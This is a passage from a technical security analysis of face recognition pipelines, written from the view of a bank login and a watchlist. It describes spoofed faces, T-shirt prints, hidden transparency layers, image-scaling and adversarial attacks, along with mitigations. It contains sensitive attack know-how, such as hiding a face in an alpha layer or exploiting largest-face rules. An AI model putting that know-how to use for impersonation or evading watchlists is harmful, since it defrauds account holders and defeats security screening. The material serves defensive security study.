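- The detector misses a real face. A bank customer then has to try again, but a wanted person walks past a watchlist camera without any search taking place.

A missed face can also help an impersonator. If he carries a picture of the customer and the detector misses his own face, it will find only the customer's.

### Why a non-face can match somebody

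The extractor cannot report that its input is not a face. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that developers usually train the detector and the extractor separately and on different data. The detector is trained on a wide range of faces, including blurred and half-hidden ones, while the extractor is trained mostly on faces clear enough to identify. If the detector puts a box around something that isn't a face, the recognition stage will still assign it to a known person unless a later step, usually a threshold on some confidence score, prevents this.

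The matcher's threshold is one such step, and it works well against random objects. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 512 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, so the bank's threshold of 0.40 is about nine standard deviations above the mean. If the embeddings of non-faces pointed in random directions, a picture of a wall would practically never match a customer.

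In practice, the embeddings of non-faces may not be random. An attacker can design a non-face whose embedding is close to the customer's, though the same image must fool both the detector and the matcher. Deng and colleagues also found that the embeddings of very poor-quality images cluster even without an attacker.

A threshold on the detector's confidence doesn't solve either problem. That score estimates how likely the box is to contain a face, so a badly blurred face can score high even when nobody could identify it.

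### Images that only the detector takes for faces

*Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (McCoyd and Wagner, 2016) presents images that a detector accepts as faces although people don't see a face in them. The images target Viola-Jones, the standard detector at the time. It compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as the eyes and the cheeks below them, and accepts a region that passes a long series of these comparisons, even if the region doesn't look like a face to a person.

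Viola-Jones outputs only yes or no, so the researchers could not calculate how each pixel affected a score and used a random search instead. The search starts with a real face and a cover picture, such as a plain white surface. Each step moves the value of one random pixel in the face image closer to its value in the cover picture, runs the detector and undoes the change if the detector no longer finds the face. After thousands of steps, the image still has the contrasts the detector needs, but people no longer recognise a face in it.

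The step-by-step search was necessary because simple blending failed. When the researchers mixed a face with a picture of granite, the detector stopped finding the face once granite exceeded 16% of the mixture, though the researchers could still see it at up to 58%.

The first images worked only as files. When the researchers displayed them on a tablet and filmed it with a webcam, the detector found nothing, because the screen and camera had blurred the picture, changed its contrast and added noise. They measured these effects and added a software simulation of them to the search. Since the noise is random, they kept a change only if the detector found the face in ten out of ten simulated camera pictures. A rule of four out of five was too weak, because the search tries so many harmful changes that some pass by luck, and it can't recover from them.

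With a white cover picture, the refined search produced images that look like abstract dot art. The detector found a face in 97% of real camera pictures of one such image, and in 70% of those of a later image from the same run. With a granite cover picture, the search failed again because the detector stopped finding the face well before people stopped seeing it.

The experiment shows that an attacker could get a false face past this detector without alerting a guard, but McCoyd and Wagner did not test whether the attacker could then be recognised and log in. An image reduced to a few contrasts has probably lost most of what an extractor needs to identify a particular person. The conditions were also favourable, because the tablet and webcam had fixed positions in a low-glare box, and McCoyd and Wagner judged for themselves what still looked like a face.

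Viola-Jones is also an old detector. Most current ones are neural networks that learn different features, so these images may well not fool them. The search method is less dated, since it needs only yes-or-no answers and an attacker could run it against any detector they can query often enough. Current services also make such mistakes without an attack. *CompareFaces*, the documentation for Amazon's cloud face comparison service, lists "an object that's misidentified as a face" among the causes of low-quality detections.

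### Faces printed on T-shirts

Even a correctly working detector puts a box around a printed face. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) tested the consequences when the face is printed on the attacker's clothes. Border agencies had already identified such T-shirts as a possible means of attack. They are cheap, look like ordinary clothing and can be hidden under a cardigan if a guard comes by.

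The researchers printed 100 computer-generated faces on 100 T-shirts. Eight people wore the shirts, at least two people per shirt, in eight poses each. A camera that records both colour and depth took 1,608 pictures of them. The researchers then ran three widely used face detectors on the pictures. The table shows how often each detector found the wearer's real face and the face on the shirt in four of the poses.

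| Pose | Face | dlib | MTCNN | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | Real | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Shirt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wearing a face mask | Real | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |
| | Shirt | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking down | Real | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| | Shirt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hands over the face | Real | 0.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |
| | Shirt | 98.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

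Ibsen and colleagues recorded whether a detector found each face, but not which face a complete system would have used. The detectors' confidence scores suggest that choosing the most confident detection would not help a system pick the real face. MTCNN and RetinaFace gave almost identical average scores to real and printed faces in every pose except the one with hands over the face. When the wearer looked down, dlib gave the face printed on the shirt a higher average score than the wearer's real face (0.56 against 0.34).

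To measure matching, the researchers cropped the faces from the shirts and passed them directly to two recognition systems, the open-source ArcFace and a commercial product. They set the thresholds at false match rates (FMR) of 0.1% and 1%. The attacker had printed the exact reference picture in one scenario and a different picture of the same person in the other.

| System | Picture on the shirt | Matches at FMR 0.1% | Matches at FMR 1% |
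|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Same as the reference | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| ArcFace | Different picture | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Commercial | Same as the reference | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Commercial | Different picture | 96.7% | 99.1% |

The rates for different pictures may be somewhat higher than they would be for real victims, because the researchers made these pictures by changing the age, pose, smile and lighting of one generated face. Two real photographs taken years apart can differ more.

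These rates also assume that the system has already selected the shirt. Against a complete system that uses RetinaFace, rejects any picture with two faces and has no liveness check, roughly 82% of attempts would succeed when the attacker covers his face with his hands. RetinaFace finds only the shirt in about 88% of those pictures, and the estimate assumes that ArcFace then matches 92.7% of them. With his face uncovered, the same system would have rejected practically every attempt, because RetinaFace found both faces.

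Liveness checks (PAD) had trouble with the shirts. Ibsen and colleagues tested two existing methods, trained on ten other kinds of attack, and three of their own that need no examples of attacks. The first of their own measures how much depth varies between 468 points on the face. The second learns what genuine colour pictures look like and flags anything unusual. The third combines the two. At a threshold that let 5% of the shirts through, the existing methods rejected 63% to 72% of genuine pictures, and the combination rejected 18.5%. Even 18.5% is too high for a bank to reject customers on this check alone, and the real rate is probably higher, because the researchers used the test data to scale the two scores they combined.

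All these liveness checks were given only the cropped face. The crop leaves out the best evidence of the attack, which is that the face is on somebody's chest. The researchers suggest checking the position of the face relative to the body, but they didn't do so in their tests, to keep the comparison with existing methods fair. This check would be easy to add because the full frame is still available when the detector runs.

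Someone who wants to avoid a watchlist only needs to hide their face from the detector. McCoyd and Wagner mention earlier work on make-up that does this. A system can respond by raising an alert when it detects a body without a face, but body detectors can also be fooled. Ibsen and colleagues describe a study in which patterns on T-shirts hid the wearer from the person detector YOLOv2 with a 57% success rate.

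### When the largest face wins

Many developers buy face comparison as an online service. The application sends two pictures and receives a similarity score, and the service has its own rule for pictures with several faces. Securing, a security testing company, examined three such services in Securing's *Before you implement Face Recognition to your app* and found that all three favoured the largest face. Current documentation confirms this for two of them:

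- Amazon's service takes the largest face in the first picture, the "source", and compares it with each of the 100 largest faces in the second, the "target".
- Microsoft's service lists the faces it finds from largest to smallest, according to Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data*. The sample program that Securing examined used the first face on the list, and therefore the largest.

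The third service, Face++, used the largest face in both pictures, according to the documentation that Securing quotes.

The rule is sensible for sorting holiday photographs, but it causes a logic error when the calling application assumes that each picture shows one person. For example, a bank might send the photo from the customer's identity card as the source and a selfie as the target. An attacker takes a selfie with a portrait of the customer on the wall behind him. The service correctly reports one face that matches and one that doesn't. If the application checks only whether there is a match, it accepts the attacker. Swapping the two pictures doesn't help, because the attacker can hold the portrait close to the camera so that it appears larger than his own face.

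A liveness check doesn't necessarily catch this, because it may examine a different face. In a 2024 preview version of Microsoft's *Face API*, the liveness check used the largest face in the first image unless the caller specified another. An application that combines such a check with a comparison against every face in the picture could correctly find that the attacker is alive and that the portrait matches. The application should choose one box and pass it to both components so that they examine the same face.

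Developers copy sample programs, so their flaws matter here. The Python program in AWS's *Comparing faces in images* returns the number of matching faces and ignores the faces that did not match. One of the two Java programs on the same page prints the confidence that the bounding box contains a face as if it were the confidence of the match. The damage is limited because the service has already removed faces below the similarity threshold. But a developer who built a stricter check on that number would be checking for any face rather than the customer's.

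An application can easily count the faces in the target picture with Amazon's service, because the response includes both matching and non-matching faces. For the source picture, the response describes only the face used for the comparison. According to AWS's *ComparedSourceImageFace*, this description includes the face's bounding box, so the application can check that the face is where the user was asked to place it. To find out whether the source picture contains other faces, the application has to run a separate detection first.

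Other services are stricter. For a liveness check combined with verification, Microsoft's *Face API* lists an error for a reference picture with several faces. *Face Image Requirements*, from the identity verification vendor Verifik, gives a separate rejection code for several faces, so the application can tell the user what to correct.

Counting faces also works only if the software and a human reviewer see the same picture. Securing hid a large face in a nearly transparent layer of an image file, behind a smaller, visible face. On a white page, people noticed only the small face. All three services compared the large face, probably because they discarded the transparency information, and reported a match with about 95% confidence. Securing recommends converting every upload to a single format without transparency before anyone looks at it or sends it to the service.

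### Why unrecognisable faces resemble each other

Deng and colleagues found that unrecognisable faces move away from their owners and gather in one place. They had expected a face, as its picture deteriorates, to drift towards the border between its owner and other people, so that two people's unrecognisable faces would still be far apart.

In one experiment, a tenth of a set of 10,000 face pictures was damaged with blur, low resolution, rotation or covered areas, and a program grouped all the embeddings by similarity. One group was more than a hundred times larger than any other, and it contained the damaged pictures. The same happened with naturally poor pictures that a detector had cropped from a public collection. The pictures in the group don't look alike, but the distances between their embeddings were about as small as those between pictures of the same person. In other areas of image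 recognition, blurred pictures usually form one group and dark ones another, but here they all ended up together.

The researchers saw the effect with several extractors and suspect that it comes from the task, which requires very fine distinctions between similar objects. Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, also found the group in very small face pictures, and many hard-to-recognise faces were close to it.

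A short calculation shows how this produces false matches. Let c₁ and c₂ be the similarities of two pictures to the centre of the group. If the embeddings have nothing else in common, the similarity between the two pictures is

s = c₁c₂

If two poor pictures each have c = 0.7, their similarity s is 0.49, which is above the bank's threshold of 0.40, so the matcher accepts them as the same person. When a poor picture is compared with a clear template with c near zero, s is also near zero and the matcher rejects the pair.

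So the false matches occur only when both pictures are poor. Suppose the bank enrolled a customer from a blurred photo. Her template lies in the group, and any stranger whose own picture is badly blurred may match it without trying to. In the IBM researchers' terms, she is a "lamb" and the stranger is a "wolf". In a search across many templates, one blurred picture can match every customer with a poor enrolment photo. Deng and colleagues didn't study attackers, but an attacker who noticed the effect could blur his picture on purpose.

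Their remedy is to let the system answer "unsure". For each picture with embedding f, the system computes the distance to the centre of the group, u:

e = 1 − u · f

If e is below 0.60 for either picture, the system doesn't trust the comparison. For the comparisons it does trust, c in the calculation above is at most 0.40 for both pictures, so the shared part adds at most 0.16 to their similarity. The method needs no new training. The researchers also found that a set of unrecognisable pictures collected with one extractor works for finding the centre for another extractor.

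An alternative is to correct the embeddings. Chai and colleagues train the system to push hard-to-recognise faces away from the group. Deng and colleagues subtracted the part of each embedding that points towards the centre, which also reduced errors. After this subtraction, the distance e equals 1 for every picture, even one of a wall, so a system that uses both the distance and the subtraction has to compute the distance first.

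### What each control stops and what it costs

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost to genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting pictures with several faces | Portraits in the background, shirts worn with the real face visible | A shirt worn with the real face hidden, a lone non-face | Everybody with a second face in view has to try again |
| Requiring a second detector to agree | Non-faces made for one detector, if they don't also fool the other | Printed faces | With dlib as the second detector, none of the frontal faces in the T-shirt study, but 8% of masked faces and 11% of those looking down |
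| General quality check | Blurred, dark or badly turned faces | Clear printed faces | Depends on the measure: one halved wrongful rejections in a test with many poor pictures, another had no effect |
| "Unsure" result for unrecognisable faces | Chance matches between poor pictures | Clear printed faces, non-faces designed to match | Fewer wrongful rejections in the same test, and almost no clear pictures flagged |

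Rejecting pictures with several faces should cause few problems for a customer alone at home but many at a busy gate. All three detectors found nearly every printed face, so a genuine customer wearing a T-shirt with a singer's portrait on it would fail every time until she covered it. An application can reduce this problem by displaying the reason for the rejection, or by ignoring faces much smaller than the main one. If it ignores them, it also has to exclude them from the comparison, or the attack using a portrait on the wall will work again.

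A second detector adds little against printed faces, because each of the three detectors found the face on the shirt in at least 98% of pictures in every pose. It is more useful against non-faces and against a detector with a hidden trigger. It could also look for faces that the first one missed. But when the attacker covered his face with his hands, the three detectors together could have found it in at most 23% of pictures, even if each had succeeded on different pictures.

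The "unsure" result has the best-documented effect on wrongful rejections. On a benchmark of celebrity photos and video frames, the ordinary matcher needed such a strict threshold to keep the false match rate (FMR) at 1 in 100,000 that it wrongly rejected 45.4% of genuine pairs. Deng and colleagues then counted every "unsure" pair as a rejection. This removed many false matches, so they could lower the threshold for the remaining pairs, and wrongful rejections fell to 18.9%. With SER-FIQ, an existing quality measure, they fell to 20.2%, and with another, FaceQnet, they didn't fall at all. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the "unsure" result made little difference (6.7% instead of 7.1%), so it mainly helps systems that need very few false matches.

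The gain should also be smaller where most pictures are good. In a collection of online videos, 99% of the frames had a distance above 0.8, and accuracy barely changed. A system that receives such pictures would rarely return an "unsure" result, and could ask for a new picture when it did.

Much of the benefit is available at enrolment, when taking a new photo takes the customer a few seconds. Microsoft rates pictures as low, medium or high quality for recognition, and recommends only high-quality ones for enrolment but accepts medium ones for identification. This fits the calculation above, because a poor login picture is far less likely to match a stranger's template by chance if all the templates are clear. Amazon's service also has a quality filter, but it is off by default, so a developer who copies the sample program doesn't get this protection.

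A quality threshold could reject some groups of people more often than others, because lighting affects how recognisable faces with dark and light skin are in a photo. Deng and colleagues checked this on a dataset of about 402,000 photos labelled by gender and ethnicity. Their threshold flagged almost nobody in any group, and no group scored consistently lower with both extractors. They call the check preliminary, and it is weak evidence about dim rooms and cheap cameras, where a threshold would reject far more people.

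## Checking preprocessing: cropping, alignment and resizing

Each preprocessing step, from decoding to alignment, produces a new image, and later components receive only that image. An attacker can therefore sometimes show one component a harmless image and the next component a different one. Preprocessing can also hinder an attack, because small changes made to one version of an image may not survive into the next.

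### How one file becomes several images

Suppose the bank lets a new customer upload her enrolment photo. A clerk views the file in a web browser, and the server passes it to the detector, the liveness check and the extractor. The clerk and the three components can each end up with a different picture.

The differences start with decoding, because two programs may read different parts of the same file. PNG and several other formats can store a fourth value for each pixel besides its three colours, called alpha, which runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). A browser uses alpha to blend the picture with the page behind it, while most recognition software discards it. Phones also often save a photo as the sensor recorded it and note in the file which way is up. A program that ignores this note gets a sideways face, which a detector trained on upright faces may miss.

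Resizing creates more versions of the image. Software can crop the face for the liveness check and the extractor from either the detector's small copy or the original file. If it uses the original, the extractor identifies a face in a different version of the image from the one in which the detector found it.

Alignment uses a similarity transform, which can shift, turn and resize a picture but can't stretch or bend it. A point (x, y) in the picture moves to

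x′ = s(x cos θ − y sin θ) + p

y′ = s(x sin θ + y cos θ) + q

where s is the change in size, θ the angle of rotation, and p and q the shift. The five landmarks give ten equations for these four unknowns, so an exact solution rarely exists. The software picks the values that bring the landmarks closest to their fixed positions, measured by the sum of the squared distances. The distances that remain are a cheap warning sign, because five points that don't lie like the features of a face will fit badly. A real face turned to the side also fits badly, so this works better as a reason to ask for a new picture than as proof of an attack.

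In the usual layout for 112 × 112 pictures, the eyes are about 35 pixels apart. If they are 350 pixels apart in the original, s is 0.1 and each pixel of the aligned face stands for a block of 10 × 10 original pixels. The method the software uses to turn those 100 pixels into one matters for security.

### Image-scaling attacks

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour reduction, which keeps one pixel from each block and drops the others. Reducing a picture from 2,560 × 1,920 pixels to 640 × 480 this way keeps 307,200 pixels, or 1 in 16, and the rest have no effect on the result. An attacker can make the kept pixels form a portrait of the customer and use the others to show somebody else. The clerk, looking at the full-size picture, sees the other person, perhaps with a faint, regular pattern of dots, while the detector receives the portrait of the customer.

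Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2019 on the scaling functions of widely used machine learning software. *Decamouflage* (2020) illustrates it with a photograph of a sheep that turns into a wolf when the software shrinks it. In the notation of *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), the attacker adds a change Δ to a source picture S so that the result looks like S but shrinks to a target picture T. As an optimisation problem, this is

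minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

The attacker's optimization problem does not include the recognition model. The extractor receives a clean picture of the target and identifies it correctly. As *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out, the attack would therefore work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example.

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the cause to scaling algorithms that do not treat all pixels equally. Nearest-neighbour reduction is the extreme case, but bilinear interpolation, a common default, has the same weakness. In its basic form, it averages the four pixels around each sampling point, however large the reduction. If each side of the image shrinks by a factor of 4, it reads 4 of every 16 pixels, and at a factor of 10 it reads 4 of every 100.

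The remedy is a filter that uses every pixel, such as area scaling, which averages the whole block. Suppose an attacker wants to darken one pixel of the small picture by 150 of the 255 brightness levels. With nearest-neighbour reduction, the attacker darkens one pixel in the block by 150, and the block's average brightness falls by only 9. With area scaling, the average has to fall by 150, so the change is visible in the large picture. Several image libraries include area scaling. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that antialiasing, which smooths a picture before shrinking it, completely stopped the attacks studied and reduced performance by a couple of percent. It also found that only some of the popular machine learning platforms are vulnerable by default, so developers should check which filter a resize function uses.

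A system can also check for the attack by shrinking an upload, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original, because a manipulated picture shrinks to an unrelated image. Detection is useful for files that somebody else has already processed. For new uploads, using the right resizing filter is simpler and has no threshold to tune.

The attacker needs to control individual pixels. He can do this when he uploads a file or injects images, but hardly when he holds a print up to a camera, because the lens and sensor blend neighbouring pixels. He also has to know the scaling method and ratio. This is a modest obstacle if the system shrinks every upload to the same well-known size, because he chooses the size of the original and can work out the ratio.

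Alignment also shrinks the image, which a developer can easily overlook. In the example with the eyes 350 pixels apart, a bilinear alignment ignores 96 of every 100 pixels, even if the earlier resize for the detector used a safe filter. This is harder to exploit, because the positions that the software reads depend on the landmarks, which the attacker would have to predict very precisely. A developer can remove the problem by first shrinking the face with an averaging filter, so that alignment hardly changes its size.

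### Pictures that hide in the transparency channel

An attack through alpha needs no knowledge of the scaling method. When a program displays a partly transparent pixel, the brightness that people see is

E = αI + (1 − α)B

where I is the stored brightness, α the alpha value and B the brightness of the background, all between 0 and 1. A stored value of 0.1, nearly black, with an alpha of 0.25 appears on a white page as 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, a light grey. Software that discards alpha reads 0.1. By choosing alpha for every pixel, an attacker can make people see one picture and software another.

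In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) examined 80 open-source vision models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of them discard the alpha channel. The other two blend the picture with a plain background. The open-source models discard alpha because one popular library reads only the three colour channels unless the developer asks for more, and with other libraries, developers remove the fourth channel themselves. Attack pictures worked every time on models that could open the file format. Xia and Chen informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which replied that they were addressing the problem.

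Face recognition was a small part of these tests, since most of the models recognise objects and only a few detect faces. In the paper's example of a person, people see a greyscale portrait of Joe Biden, but Amazon's service identifies Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence. This shows that a service can identify the hidden face, but the test didn't compare that face with an enrolled template. In Securing's test, described earlier, three face comparison services matched a face in a nearly transparent layer, which is closer to a bank's situation. Given both results, a verification system that accepts files with transparency is probably vulnerable.

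The attack works only in greyscale pictures or greyscale areas because one alpha value applies to all three colours of a pixel, so an ordinary colour selfie is a poor carrier. Blending with white can also only brighten a pixel, so the hidden picture has to be darker than the visible one everywhere. Xia and Chen built a detector that uses this brightness difference. It blends the file with 256 shades of background and flags it if the brightness values of the hidden and visible pictures overlap by less than 5%. It sorted 1,000 attack pictures and 1,000 harmless ones without an error, though the harmless ones came from a general image search, not a face recognition service.

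Most face systems don't need such a detector. A camera does not produce transparent pixels, so a selfie with them has been through other software and the system can refuse it. For other uploads, the server can also use Securing's remedy and remove the transparency once, before anybody looks at the file. Removing it separately in each component would not be enough. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the attack to object detection in video, so the same rule should apply to video and animated image formats.

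### How the detector's crop changes an attack

Scaling and transparency attacks give the extractor a clean picture of somebody else, but the small changes in an adversarial example reach the extractor only after the system has cropped and shrunk the picture in its own way.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters for dodging. The researchers altered 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities with three published attacks. The attacker knew the recognition model exactly, but the system could use a different detector or shrinking method from the attacker's. The table shows the results for LowKey, one of the three attacks, when the attacker prepared the photos with the detector MTCNN. The threshold for each detector allows a false match rate (FMR) of 5%.

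| Detector in the target system | Average similarity to the original photo | Successful dodging |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.58 | 100% |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% |
| YOLO | 0.04 | 98% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% |
| Centerface | 0.46 | 94% |
| dlib | 0.56 | 96% |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 95% |

MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLO crop faces similarly, and the attack transfers between them. The other detectors undo much of its effect on the embedding, but the success rate often doesn't reflect this because each detector has its own threshold. The attack did worst when pictures prepared with Centerface or MediaPipe were used against OpenCV, succeeding only 22% of the time, a drop of 78 percentage points.

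The downscaling method made little difference, with one exception. MI-FGSM, a standard attack that alters the whole image in many small steps, barely moved the embedding when the attacker prepared it with nearest-neighbour downscaling. This is probably because the attacker then gets information only about the few pixels that this method reads.

These tests reused the crop from the original photo. A real system detects the face again in the altered photo, and the alterations disturb the detector. When Croft and colleagues repeated the detection with MTCNN on both sides, the face box moved slightly and LowKey's average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. An attack can therefore lose part of its effect even when the attacker knows the whole system.

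The attacker can recover much of the lost success by preparing the picture for several detectors and downscaling methods at once. This raised LowKey's success against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. The detectors he prepared for came from the same software collection as those in the target systems, so the result is weaker evidence that the method works against a detector he has never seen. Croft and colleagues also used photos that were already aligned, so they did not test the alignment step that most systems apply after detection.

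### What alignment does to dodging attacks

Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) filled that gap in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. They studied ways people can alter their own photos before posting them so that face search engines don't match them. The purpose is privacy, but technically this is dodging, and a wanted person could use the same methods.

Published tests of these methods often report success rates above 90%. The three researchers examined how 13 of the methods, dating from 2021 to 2026, were tested, mostly by reading the released code. Seven tests shrank the whole photo to the network's input size, four cropped the photo to the detector's box, and one had no documented procedure. Only the test of TIP-IM, the oldest method, aligned the face as real systems do.

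The researchers then passed the files from the whole-photo test through detection, alignment and cropping. The attacker had used three recognition models to prepare these files, and the researchers tested them on a fourth. The table shows the share of 1,000 photos that no longer matched the original, at thresholds set for an FMR of 1%. The face-focused attack comes from the researchers' earlier work and makes most of its changes to the face. The last column gives results for new files, which the attacker prepared to account for alignment.

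| Attack and recognition models | Whole photo shrunk | Face aligned | Face aligned, attack prepared for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, four older models | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Face-focused, four older models | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| MI-FGSM, three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Face-focused, three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

On the older models, MI-FGSM loses 56% of its measured success and the face-focused attack loses 7%. One of the models used to prepare the MI-FGSM attack had received its pictures in the wrong number format, and correcting this reduced the MI-FGSM loss to 36%. On the newer models, the loss exceeds 70% with or without the correction. On Face++, a commercial service, MI-FGSM succeeded with 13.1% of 99 photos, close to its 13.0% in the laboratory with alignment and far below its 72.0% without.

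The change in sampling weakens the attack far more than cropping off altered parts of the photo does. When Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps one at a time, MI-FGSM lost 4.7 percentage points from cropping, 1.5 from rotation and 26.6 from the change in sampling. Shrinking a face region of about 199 pixels to 112 leaves the face 1.28 times larger than shrinking a whole photo of 256 pixels to 112. The software therefore samples the photo at different positions from those the attacker planned for.

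MI-FGSM is very sensitive to those positions because it relies on fine detail. Moving only the positions by about one pixel of the original cut its success on one model from 66.0% to 10.5%. The face-focused attack makes coarser changes and lost at most 3.5 points on any model, but it weakens steadily as the face becomes larger than expected. Forcing MI-FGSM to make coarse changes too reduced its loss under the one-pixel move from 30.0 points to 1.2.

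TIP-IM was a good test of this explanation because it prepares its changes on an aligned face. It should therefore do badly in the whole-photo test and better in a real system, and the researchers recorded this prediction before the experiment. With alignment, TIP-IM's success rate rose from 17.8% to 42.9%, so the usual test had ranked it far too low.

A success rate is an awkward measure of such losses, because an attack that nearly always fails has nothing to lose and one that nearly always succeeds can weaken unnoticed. When the researchers made MI-FGSM's changes stronger in steps, the loss from alignment went from 2.7 points to 22.2 and back to 5.2. They therefore also report the difference in similarity between the altered and the original photo:

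Δcos = cos(whole photo) − cos(aligned face)

A negative value means the photo stays closer to its owner after alignment than the usual test suggests. The value doesn't depend on a threshold. In the same series, it ranged only from −0.028 to −0.037. On the newer models it was −0.239 for MI-FGSM and −0.142 for the face-focused attack, compared with −0.109 and −0.013 on the older ones. One older model, MobileFace, often went in the opposite direction, and the researchers can only partly explain why.

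To prepare the attack for alignment, the attacker includes the similarity transform in the calculation, and so optimises what the extractor will receive. This gained between 24 and 58 points on the individual newer models and on Face++. LowKey had already included the transform in 2021.

### Thresholds taken from another pipeline

The same paper found a second error, which matters to anyone who sets a matcher's threshold. Ten of the 13 methods use the same four thresholds, one for each of four recognition models. These thresholds are supposed to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. The researchers traced them back to code from 2021, but none of the papers explains where the values come from.

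| Recognition model | Inherited threshold | Actual FMR, whole photo | Actual FMR, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 5.4% | 0.8% |

The thresholds roughly fit aligned faces but are too low for whole photos. Whole photos of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike, so a higher threshold is needed to avoid matching them. These figures come from 500 unnamed photos, assumed to show 500 different people. A repeat with 500 named people gave 1.5% to 8.9% for whole photos and 0.5% to 2.0% for aligned faces.

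A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two published impersonation methods, AMT-GAN and DiffAM. With correct thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate on whole photos fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, and DiffAM's fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. The DiffAM result should be read with caution because its developers reported 75.8%, far higher than the rerun found.

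In the reruns with correct thresholds, AMT-GAN lost 1.3 points under alignment, which is within the margin of error, and DiffAM gained 8.1. Alignment has therefore been shown to weaken dodging attacks, but not impersonation attacks. This matters for a watchlist, but gives a bank no reason to think that alignment protects its login against impersonation.

The threshold error matters to the bank even if nobody attacks. Suppose its developers set the threshold for an FMR of 1% with aligned faces, and later replace alignment with a simple crop of the detector's box to save time. When the researchers tested this change on the three newer models, the FMR rose to between 2.6% and 8.9%. The bank therefore needs a new threshold after any change to the crop, including one that comes with a supplier's update.

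### Whether preprocessing is a defence

Both studies found that dodging works less well when the attacker has not planned for the preprocessing, and that planning for it restores most of the effect. Both also found that the interpolation method hardly matters as long as the system takes the same region at the same scale. The choice of detector was decisive in Croft and colleagues' study, but with alignment, MI-FGSM succeeded about equally often with MTCNN (24.4%) and RetinaFace (25.2%). These results are compatible because alignment moves the landmarks to the same fixed positions whichever detector found them. A system with alignment therefore gains little protection from an unusual detector.

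Keeping the exact procedure secret doesn't help much either. An attacker who varied the picture's size at random while preparing the face-focused attack, without knowing the landmarks, got half the improvement on the older models. An attacker who prepared for the common 112-pixel layout kept at least 87% of the gain when the system used other sizes or a wider crop. Most systems use that layout, so an attacker can usually guess it.

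A designer might instead shift the crop randomly by about a pixel at each login. That would defeat plain MI-FGSM but barely affect the face-focused attack. Designers can count preprocessing as an obstacle to attackers who reuse images made for another system, such as altered photos already on the web, but they need another defense against attackers who prepare for their specific system.

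## Checking the matcher: adversarial images, master faces and morphs

An attacker who has prepared for a system's cropping and alignment controls what the extractor receives. The matcher's comparison is then the only remaining check before he gets into the customer's account. To pass it, he needs a similarity of at least 0.40 to her template.

### How small changes add up

The optimisation problem given earlier looks for the smallest change that gets the attacker accepted. He can also set a limit on the change and get as close to the customer's template as possible. With f as the extractor and t as her template, as before, and δ as the change he adds to his aligned picture x, he solves

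maximise s(f(x + δ), t) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where i runs over the 37,632 numbers in the picture and ε is the largest change he allows to any of them. For dodging, he uses his own template as t and minimises s instead. He can also pursue both aims at once. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, define an attack that has to match one set of people and avoid matching another. Their example is a wanted criminal who applies for a licence online in somebody else's name.

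A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the extractor and matcher together simply multiplied each input, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and added up the results. Changing input i by δᵢ would then shift the score by wᵢδᵢ. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones, so every change pushes the score up. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001 and he changes each input by 0.01, the total shift is

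37,632 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.38

A change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice, but it would raise the stranger's score from 0.18 to 0.56. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.002, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. So a network that works well on grainy pictures can still fail against a change calculated to raise the score.

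Real extractors behave almost linearly when the change is very small. In a white-box attack, the attacker calculates the weights for the current picture, takes a small step, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats until the score passes the threshold.

The same arithmetic explains why patterns that people wear tend to be conspicuous. An attacker who can alter only a twentieth of the picture has to change each input there by about 0.12, or 30 brightness levels, to get from 0.18 to 0.40.

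### Attacking a network without its weights

Without the weights, an attacker can rely on transfer from a substitute network or, if the system returns scores, try many changes and keep those that raise the score. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares these routes on four networks that recognise faces in near-infrared light. The researchers used printed glasses designed by Cohen and Sharif in 2023 for the white-box and transfer attacks, and their own invention, patches of transparent ink that absorbs infrared, for the score-based attack. The table shows average success rates over three datasets, with the glasses or ink added to the pictures by software.

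| Attack | What the attacker has | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | The target network's weights | 91% | 67% |
| Glasses | A different network | 38% | 19% |
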